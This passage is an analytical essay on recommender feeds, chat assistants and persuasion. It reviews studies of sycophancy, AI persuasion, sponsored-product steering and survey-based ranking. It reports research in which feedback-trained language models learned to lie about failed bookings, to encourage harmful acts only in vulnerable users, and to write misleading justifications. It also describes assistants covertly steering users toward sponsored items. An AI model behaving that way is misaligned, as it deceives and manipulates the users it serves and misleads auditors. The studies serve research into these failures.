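Perfect matching beats the best single message by only half a percentage point. If the company guesses each customer's type correctly 80% of the time, the average falls to 10.5%, the same as with the best single message. Yet a study that compared matched messages with mismatched ones (8% and 9%) would find a difference of 2.5 points, which sounds like a strong effect.

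The best-known experiments disagree about whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. In 2024, Sandra Matz and co-authors found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological traits were more persuasive than its untailored messages. In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages using people's personal details. The messages were persuasive, but overall the tailored ones did no better than the rest. Personal data may add little when a general message is already good. A model that can hold a conversation has other advantages, such as answering a particular person's objections.

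### Would a generated feed be irresistible?

People who fear a generated feed that nobody can put down assume that someone can afford to run it. Uploaders pay to make ordinary videos, whereas the company running a generated feed has to pay for the computing that makes them. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* notes that OpenAI gave no reason for closing the app, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to the computing power the app used.

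BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* cites unconfirmed reports that Sora could have cost upwards of $15 million a day. Estimated purchases in the app totaled $2.1 million over its lifetime, which would cover about three and a half hours at that rate. At a hundredth of that cost, they would have covered two weeks. Cheaper models will presumably make cost less of a limit on generated video, and it hardly limits written ads and still images, which are already very cheap to generate.

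The novelty may also have worn off. iAfrica cites estimates that Sora's monthly downloads fell by two thirds, from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February. But downloads count new users, so existing users could have kept watching as much as before. The November peak also coincided with the launch of the Android version.

Sora's history at least shows that an endless supply of synthetic video is not enough to keep people watching. Generated feeds have to compete with TikTok, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he got "addicted" to while researching it for Sora. He says he once scrolled for three hours.

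People's dislike of synthetic material is a less reliable protection. Instagram, quoted in Android Central's *Is it AI?*, says that users "don’t like seeing a profile that seems human" and then finding out that it is AI-generated. These users object to being misled, and people may feel differently about openly artificial videos, such as the AI-animated dramas about feuding fruit that have spread widely.

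Viewers' time is also limited. Kuaishou's users already spend more than two hours a day on the platform, so time spent on generated videos must come mostly from other videos, or else from sleep and work. This limits the total harm to viewers but does not protect people who make videos. Nathaniel Lubin argued in 2024 that generative AI may widen the gap between content that gets views and content that doesn't, unless platforms change their systems to favour human creators (Berkman Klein Center).

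Together these limits make an irresistible feed unlikely in the near term, at least for video. But a generated feed could still do harm if it were only slightly harder to leave than today's feeds. Users would have longer sessions that are worth less to them, the effect Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

### Labels on realistic content

On December 2, 2026, Meta began restricting unlabeled, realistic AI-generated posts on Facebook and Instagram. Until then, it had required labels for realistic video and audio, and the new rule adds images. Creators must label anything people could reasonably mistake for a real photo or recording, but they don't have to label cartoons or posts with only minor AI edits.

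When Meta detects a realistic AI post without the required label, it can stop recommending it, so that perhaps only the account's followers see it. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) lists Explore, suggested Reels and feed recommendations among the places affected. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. Creators can restore a post by adding the label, or ask for a review if they think Meta made a mistake.

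The rule depends on detecting watermarks and other signals left by the tools that made the content. Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* notes that some editing tools also trigger the warnings, and Meta admits that its system makes mistakes and misses things. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, because so many fake veterans and faith healers are already on its platforms.

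Instagram says it does not penalise posts for carrying an AI label, according to NDTV Profit's *Instagram Blocks Unlabelled Realistic AI Images And Videos From Recommendations*. But labelled posts could still lose reach if viewers swipe past them more often, because a ranking based on predicted engagement would show them to fewer people. This would put creators who label their posts honestly at a disadvantage to those who leave off the label and aren't caught.

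The label addresses a real harm. Viewers who are fooled by a fake veteran's appeal are worse off than viewers who know it is fake, certainly if welfare includes true beliefs. But a labelled video can be as compulsive to watch as an unlabelled one, and the rule does not change how Meta ranks the video.

### Explanations made for a learner

The same technology could also help people directly. Pocket lets people who can't program make a game for their friends, and a generator could make useful things that nobody has posted because too few people need them. Suppose a woman wants to understand the interest on her loan. She can multiply but hasn't learned exponents, and most of the videos she finds assume too much math or aren't in her language. A model could write an explanation in her language using the figures from her loan, with a question at the end to check that she understood it.

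The generate-and-select loop would work here too, with a different score. The system could keep the explanations after which learners solve a new problem a week later, instead of the ones people watch longest. This is easier to measure than most effects on welfare. The problems would have to come from a source other than the model that writes the explanations, because that model could teach a mistake and then mark it as correct, just as the simulated shoppers accepted a silicone case that nobody had described.

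## Chat assistants that recommend and persuade

Suppose a woman with a sore knee wants running shoes. A shopping site shows her forty pairs, ordered by how likely similar shoppers are to buy them. If she asks a chat assistant such as ChatGPT instead, it recommends one pair and explains why in a paragraph. If she says the pair is too expensive, the assistant can suggest a cheaper one or explain why the first is worth the money.

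A chat assistant that picks running shoes for a customer from a very large stock is doing a recommender's job. But she has told it about her knee, her budget and the race she has entered, none of which appear in a click log. She sees only the pair it picked, so she can't notice that another would have suited her better. If she hesitates, the assistant can argue for its choice. Honest and dishonest salespeople both do all of this, so whether she benefits depends a lot on what the assistant's training rewards.

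People already use assistants this way on a large scale. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT's share of consumer product research rose from 2% to 30% in two years.

### Training on approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company shapes an assistant's behaviour. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts, so the combined score works much like a feed's ranking score.

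Suppose a man asks whether he should quit his job to sell candles. A candid reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on expected thumbs-up. A flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much of the weight goes to the thumbs, with the rest going to quality:

| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

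Above a weight of 0.375, training favours flattery, although nobody at the company set out to reward it.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On April 24, 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

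The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so the ratings may have contributed more or less than its account suggests.

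OpenAI's checks before launch failed to stop the sycophantic version. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured approval. If training has raised approval by flattering people, such a trial will count the flattery as an improvement, just as a test of session length will give a better score to an app that is harder to put down.

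### Learning whom to mislead

Most people can spot a model that flatters everybody. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated whether a model could learn to treat only some users badly. They took a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained for safety, let it talk to simulated users, and trained it on the conversations the users rated especially well or badly. They then repeated the process with the updated model. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

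| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having tried it, because the simulated users then enjoyed themselves | To leave out the drawbacks |
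| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded it. This was unrealistic for the users tempted by drugs or theft, since many real people in that position would value a hard truth. The researchers therefore made most of those users independent-minded, leaving only a small share who rewarded encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

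A hypothetical example shows how this can raise approval. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Sound advice gets approval from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets approval from 10% and 90%. Giving everyone sound advice earns 79.0% approval overall, and giving everyone encouragement earns 11.6%. Giving encouragement only to the vulnerable users and sound advice to the rest earns 80.2%. A company tracking average approval would see a 1.2-point improvement over giving everyone sound advice.

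Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer. Using a second model to screen out conversations with harmful replies before training worked better, but not consistently. In the booking setting, the screening stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the drug and theft setting, it removed the blatant cases, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

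When the researchers had a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the assistant cared about the user.

The researchers ran the experiment without human participants, partly because including them could be unethical. Except in the runs with safety examples, they rewarded only approval, whereas OpenAI's main reward signal limited flattery until other changes weakened its influence. The models were small by current standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters), so the results show what this kind of training can produce but give little evidence of how often current assistants behave this way.

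They do suggest that harm can arise more directly than in the simulated feeds, where a recommender gained by planning ahead and changing its users' preferences. Here the model looked just one or two replies ahead, and it only had to recognise the users who already rewarded bad advice.

### What makes an assistant persuasive

An assistant that can answer doubts may also be able to change minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The study compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

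With the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points. The experiments also varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | +2.9 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | +3.5 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open-weight models) | +2.3 |
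| The same selection with companies' finished models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

Personal information had the smallest effect. The models received each participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and political party. No method of using this information added more than one point. This agrees with the earlier finding that tailored political messages did no better overall than untailored ones.

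However, both groups got some tailoring, because a model without a profile still responds to what the person says. The 0.4 measures only what a profile adds to that. An assistant that remembers a year of someone's conversations has much more to work with than nine details. Knowing about the person probably also matters more for products than for politics, since the case for a tax is much the same for everybody, while the right shoe depends on the buyer's knees.

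The number of checkable claims a model made predicted how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was instructed to use facts, and 78% otherwise. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion, since instructing one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

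### Against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the same before-and-after method to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

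| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made over 50% more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

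The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and it tied with the coached debaters. So its advantage came mainly from volume. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both kinds were about equally persuasive, and people who received more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

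In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by 21p.

When the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. But these were single conversations with strangers who were paid to take part. No experiment of this kind has covered the effect of returning to an assistant every day, as people do.

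Persuasion does not necessarily harm the person persuaded. Someone who changes their mind because of accurate facts is better informed, and the donors may be glad they gave. The worry for recommendations is that assistants normally answer in the same style that persuades people, with fast, confident replies full of specifics. A company that wanted to sell a particular shoe would hardly need to change how its assistant writes.

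### Sponsored recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether chat assistants can steer people toward sponsored products. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or an assistant that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people who used search, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected if sponsorship had no influence. The figure was 61.2% among people whose assistant was trying to persuade them.

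So the assistant moved a net 39 or so people in every hundred from an unsponsored choice to a sponsored one. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no better on average than the others. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of participants detected it.

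An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), placed products in a chatbot's ordinary replies. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed the products or brands, but fewer realised these were ads. Roughly half of those shown a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it.

ChatGPT currently shows labelled ads below its answers, and OpenAI says the ads do not influence the answers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* describes the rules for the test, which began in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation and, unless the user turns personalisation off, to past chats. It shows no ads in conversations about health or politics, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but not the conversations.

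ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. According to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had tried the ads, which ran in 89 countries and only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI said in August that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

In 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" (The Hacker News, *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults*, 2026). He has since ruled out letting advertisers pay for a better place in the answer itself, which he said would be "catastrophic". The book experiment suggests he is right that the danger lies in paid placement within answers.

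ChatGPT's ads are nonetheless becoming somewhat less visibly separate from its answers. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that the ads first appeared in a shaded box with an unmissable "sponsored" label at the top, and that the latest format has no box and a less obvious label off to the side. An OpenAI spokesperson maintained that the ads remain distinct from the answers. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request, as well as agents sponsored by businesses. If users can chat with a shoe company's agent inside ChatGPT, what the agent is allowed to say will matter more than how it is labeled.

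Ads also create a conflict of interest that labels cannot remove. If the assistant has already named the best shoe at the best price, the ad underneath has little to offer, as an executive at an advertising analytics firm points out in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. The executive suggests that advertisers add discounts. OpenAI could instead make the ad more valuable by making the answer less complete. No evidence suggests that it does this, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

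### Are assistants repeating the feeds' mistake?

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that they are. Developers train assistants on ratings of individual replies, which assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what benefits them over time. The Google researchers compare this with early recommenders, which optimised for clicks and views. They review studies of possible costs in four areas:

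| Area | What the user notices at once | What may build up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work | Loss of skill and critical thinking |
| Relationships | Company, advice on conflicts | Less patience with other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence, less resilience |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, a place to explore | Less trust in one's own judgment |

The comparison fits the GPT-4o episode closely. In both cases, a company combined several imperfect signals, gave more weight to one that was easy to collect, and approved the result in a trial that measured the same thing. Denton and colleagues also warn about the usual next step, which is to move from clicks to "long-term value". Platforms that did this mostly measured long-term value by whether people kept coming back, which can reward dependence.

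But a thumbs-up is a more considered signal than watch time, and developers also train assistants on written principles. Denton and colleagues reply that these methods still mostly judge isolated responses. Even so, OpenAI noticed its assistant's flattery within three days, while Facebook took two years to cut the weight on reshares, although flattery is easy to notice and a slow loss of skill would not show up within days.

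The business incentives differ too. A company earns more from every extra minute someone spends on its feed, but a chat subscriber pays the same fee however long they talk, and each reply uses computing power that the company pays for. Advertising weakens this difference because a longer conversation on a free plan has room for more ads, so the analogy with feeds is becoming more accurate for people who don't pay.

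It fits least well where a good answer causes the harm. If a student has an assistant write her essays, she loses practice even if every essay is honest and excellent. A better measure of her satisfaction wouldn't reveal a problem, because she got what she asked for and may still be pleased with it years later. Whether the assistant should make her do some of the work is a question about paternalism, which Denton and colleagues acknowledge but don't settle.

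The evidence for long-term costs is also mixed. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded as they used AI, but also studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness. They say that current training methods are not the only cause of these risks, and that outcomes years later are hard to trace to any particular model behaviour.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would probably catch crude flattery, which users tire of. It would help less with someone who has come to rely on the assistant for every decision and is very satisfied with it, for the same reason that a gambler's contentment doesn't show that the feed that taught him to bet was good for him. Many recommendations are easier to check. For example, the assistant could ask the woman about her knee two months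 after she buys the shoes.

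## Training recommenders on what users say they value

A feed can show a person hundreds of items a day, and few people would answer a question about each one. Companies that want to rank by users' answers therefore ask about a small random sample of items, train a model to predict how each user would answer about the other items, and add that prediction to the ranking score with its own weight.

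In the earlier example, the friend's update scored 0.30 and the insulting post scored 0.65 when the feed counted only likes and replies. Suppose the model predicts a 0.6 probability that the user would call the update "worth my time" and a 0.2 probability that they would say the same of the insulting post, and the company gives that answer a weight of 2.

| Post | Likes and replies | Predicted answer | Score |
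|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's update | 0.30 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.20 | 1.50 |
| An insulting political post | 0.65 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 | 1.05 |

The friend's update now goes first, as it would at any weight above 0.875.

This works only if the model can tell the two posts apart. A model with little information makes predictions close to the average. If it predicted chances of 0.45 and 0.35, the scores would be 1.20 and 1.35, and the insult would still rank first unless the weight rose above 3.5.

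In practice, predictions of users' answers are often weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Staff from one platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. Predictions this weak are unreliable for any single post but still useful across many posts. If answers follow a bell curve, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean.

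### From clickbait filters to survey models

Companies were adjusting feeds to serve particular values before they used surveys to rank content. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues describe how companies dealt with clickbait. At first, engineers used simple measures, such as how long people stayed on a page after clicking. Later, Facebook, Flipboard and others had people label examples of clickbait and trained classifiers on the labels, which worked better. In most of the paper's cases, a company likewise notices a problem, trains a classifier to detect it and adjusts the ranking.

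This method is weak because it reacts to one problem at a time, usually one that designers and their friends can see. A fix can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, which weighted reshares heavily, was an explicit attempt to promote well-being.

Surveys let users supply the training labels. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used models that predict survey answers. YouTube described such a model in 2019 and again in 2021.

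Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account. Every day, Facebook interrupts a random sample of viewing sessions to ask, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking model's predictions of actions such as likes and shares as inputs. The system then modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest.

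| Measure | Old rule of thumb | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos it called a match that viewers agreed were one | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that viewers counted about 39% of the videos as a match. Always predicting "no match" would therefore have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model improves on the old rule, but it is only 11 points more accurate than always predicting "no match", and more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not.

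Meta reports that in its own test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If these results hold up, a company can sometimes give people more of what they say they like without losing engagement.

These results show less about welfare. The man who stayed for three hours might truthfully say that every video matched his interests, and so might someone with an eating disorder watching dieting videos. Meta also judged the change partly by the same question the model was trained to predict. Asking users a different question the next morning would have been a harder test.

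### Who answers, and how truthfully

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as scarce but as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction. It is safe to assume that the answers are scarce, but not that they directly reflect satisfaction.

The scarcity of survey responses matters less if the sample is random. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary engagement data is also unrepresentative, because a small share of users produce most of the likes and comments, whereas a company can choose at random whom to survey. However, the company can't choose who answers. Suppose it asks 500 heavy users and 500 light users whether a kind of video is worth their time. Of the heavy users, 50 answer and 30 say yes. Of the light users, 10 answer and 2 say yes. The raw result is 32 out of 60, or 53%. If the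 company counts each heavy user's answer 10 times and each light user's 50 times to make up for those who didn't reply, the result falls to 40%.

Meta makes a correction of this kind. It works if the people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't. If the light users who are most dissatisfied with the app dismiss the question, the corrected figure is still too high. The survey also misses everyone who has already quit.

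People may also answer surveys as the person they would like to be, so a feed trained on their answers could fill up with documentaries they approve of but don't watch. The rise in engagement on Reels is evidence against this, at least for a question about interests. So is an older result from YouTube, which demoted videos that a classifier had marked as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A company that had stopped the test after three weeks would have concluded that people who disapproved of such videos still wanted to watch them.

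The wording of the question also favours one account of welfare over another. "Did you enjoy this?" measures felt experience. "Are you glad you watched it?", asked a day later, comes closer to measuring informed preference, and a quiz on the contents would measure knowledge. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their past month's recommendations and use, and asking how well it matches their goals. That would probably produce more considered answers, but a single rating would cover thousands of items and give little indication of which to show less often.

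A predicted survey answer can also become a worse guide once a feed ranks by it. If posts with thoughtful captions get a boost, people will write thoughtful captions for the same kinds of videos they posted before. The company can catch this by continuing to survey users about random items, and can correct it by retraining the model when its predictions get worse. A change in what the answers mean is harder to catch. Videos that congratulate viewers on learning something might get excellent ratings from people who learned nothing, much as GPT-4o's flattery got good ratings from users who tried it.

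Users can also like the items they are shown without being better off. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking seldom affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A platform can therefore raise its item ratings for years without knowing whether its users' lives have improved.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Few users answer surveys, but all of them leave a record of behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to learn how much each behaviour reveals about value. The designer picks one behaviour, called the anchor, whose meaning they are willing to assume, and uses it to interpret the others. For Twitter notifications, the researchers used the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

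Let $V$ be 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not, let $A$ be 1 if they press the button, and let $b$ stand for everything else they do with it. Since every press comes from someone who didn't value the notification,

$$P(V=0 \mid b) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid b)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0,\, b)}.$$

Although the numerator can be calculated from the logs, nobody can directly observe the denominator, which is how often people press the button on notifications they don't value. The researchers estimated it by comparing notifications chosen by an algorithm with others Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued half of the algorithm's notifications and none of the random ones. They also assumed that pressing the button doesn't lead to any of the other behaviours, and that a press means the same thing whatever the user did before it.

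Suppose people press the button on 2.4% of the notifications they click on. If they press it on 4% of all unwanted notifications, the formula gives 2.4 / 4 = 60%, so most clicks would be on notifications that people didn't want. But people often click to find out what a notification is about before they reject it. If they press the button on 8% of the unwanted notifications they have clicked on, the formula gives 2.4 / 8 = 30%, so a click would be a good sign that the person wanted the notification.

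The same thing happened with three days of real Twitter data. When the model ignored the link between clicking and pressing the button, it put the chance that a user valued a notification they had clicked on at 0.32, below the starting assumption of 0.5. With the link included, it gave these results:

| Behaviour | Chance that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | 0 |
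| Clicking on it | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.93 |

The order looks sensible, and no engineer had to set the weights by hand. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, though, and the last row is suspicious. Replies are the signal that X's former head of product later blamed for most of the ragebait in the feed. Someone who enjoys telling strangers that they are wrong has no reason to press "See less often", so the method would count an angry reply as strong evidence of value. (Notifications in 2020 may have drawn friendlier replies than the feed does now.)

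Another anchor would have its own faults. The researchers considered the "favorite" button, but people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely. They suggest checking inferred value against survey answers, which would be the obvious way to find out whether people who reply to a post are glad they saw it. However, their paper tests only whether the results relate to each other as expected.

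### Inferring value from whether people come back

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the timing of a user's return visits to separate the two selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. They assume that an impulsive pull brings the user back soon and then fades, whereas a worthwhile visit makes a return more likely over a much longer period.

In the model, the user's rate of visits at time $t$ is

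$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{s<t} \left[\, \alpha^1_s\, \beta^1 e^{-\beta^1 (t-s)} + \alpha^2_s\, \beta^2 e^{-\beta^2 (t-s)} \right], \qquad \beta^1 > \beta^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of earlier visits, and the sum runs over those earlier visits $s$. Each one triggers $\alpha^1_s$ further visits on average through impulse and $\alpha^2_s$ through value. Both depend on how well the items shown match two vectors, one for what the user finds hard to resist and one for what they find worthwhile. The decay rates $\beta^1$ and $\beta^2$ set how quickly each effect fades.

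With the decay rates from the paper's simulations, 4 and 1, and time measured in days, compare a compulsive visit ($\alpha^1 = 0.4$, $\alpha^2 = 0.1$) with a useful one ($\alpha^1 = 0.1$, $\alpha^2 = 0.4$):

| Extra visits per day | After the compulsive visit | After the useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total extra visits triggered | 0.5 | 0.5 |

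Counting visits would not distinguish the two, but their timing does, because after about 11 hours the useful visit makes the user more likely to return than the other does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, timing alone is sufficient to recover both vectors. The platform can then rank items using only the vector for what the user finds worthwhile.

The proof requires that the two effects fade at different speeds and that the items shown vary enough. It also requires that what the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, and any feed that adapts to its users' habits would violate this condition.

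The paper tests the method only on data generated from its own model. In these tests, ranking by the recovered vector gave the user the highest possible value. Ranking by a mixture of both vectors, a stand-in for engagement, gave roughly half as much when the two vectors conflicted even slightly. One test fitted about a million visits by a single simulated user, and a person who opens an app ten times a day would need some 280 years to make that many. A platform would therefore have to pool data from people who seem alike, as the paper suggests, even though they differ.

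The most serious objection to the method concerns habit. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, in which people return whatever their visits are like. If someone has opened the same app every night for years out of habit, the pull doesn't fade, and the model would count it as lasting value. The experiments in which people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook suggest that such users are common enough to matter. The method also underrates anything that solves a problem for good, such as an explanation of loan interest that a borrower understands and has no reason to come back to.

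Inferring value from return visits is also different from trying to maximise them. According to the paper, a platform could raise its number of daily users by making each visit more compulsive, because impulse also brings people back. Return visits are a useful signal only to a company that separates the effect of impulse from the effect of value and does not exploit impulse.

### Language models as interviewers and stand-ins

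All these methods work with very little information, such as a number from 1 to 5 or the time of a visit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. The user may care about the awards, the singer or her dress, and the like doesn't show which. A language model could ask, and follow up on the answer. It could ask the man with the three-hour evening whether he was tired, lonely or enjoying himself, and what he would have preferred.

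An interview by an AI assistant would share some of a survey's problems. Fewer people would sit through it, so the sample would probably be less representative. A new problem is that assistants can be so persuasive that they could lead people towards the answers their owners want.

Language models can also help interpret users' past behavior. In the two-post example, a model that reads replies could learn to predict friendly and hostile ones separately. Suppose each post has a 0.01 chance of a friendly reply, and the insult also has a 0.05 chance of a hostile one. If only friendly replies count, with the same weight of 10, the friend's update still scores 0.30 and the insult drops to 0.15. But the company is guessing at users' motives without asking them, and some people enjoy a fierce argument and are glad they had it.

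Language models can also simulate users, so that a company can test a new ranking before any person sees it, which is attractive when the change might do harm. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Woven by Toyota, measured how well simulated users match real people. The researchers gave 1,000 simulated users 20 items each, half of which the corresponding person had interacted with, and asked them to pick out those items. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

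| Simulator | Films | Books | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecAgent | 58% | 60% | 63% |
| Agent4Rec | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| SimUSER | 79% | 82% | 79% |
| AlignUSER+ | 83% | 85% | 83% |

The team built the last two simulators itself and ran all the tests. It also reports that the simulated users' behaviour scored above 4 out of 5 for looking human, but another language model gave those scores.

An accuracy of 83% would be good enough for many comparisons if the mistakes were random. Suppose 52% of real users would find feed A worth their time and 50% would say so of feed B. A simulator that is right 83% of the time, whatever the true answer, would estimate 51.3% and 50%, which keeps the feeds in the right order. But if it also overrated the polite, well-written posts that fill feed B, raising that feed's estimate by two points, it would rank B above A. Simulating more users wouldn't help, because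 they would all share the same bias.

Bougie and colleagues note that a language model's simulation of a person tends to reflect the model's own biases, and that earlier simulators produce plausible but wrong ratings for obscure items. In the Twitter audit, GPT-4's answers about tweets showed much the same overall pattern as people's answers. This is encouraging for estimating average responses, but it doesn't show that a model can predict a particular person's answers.

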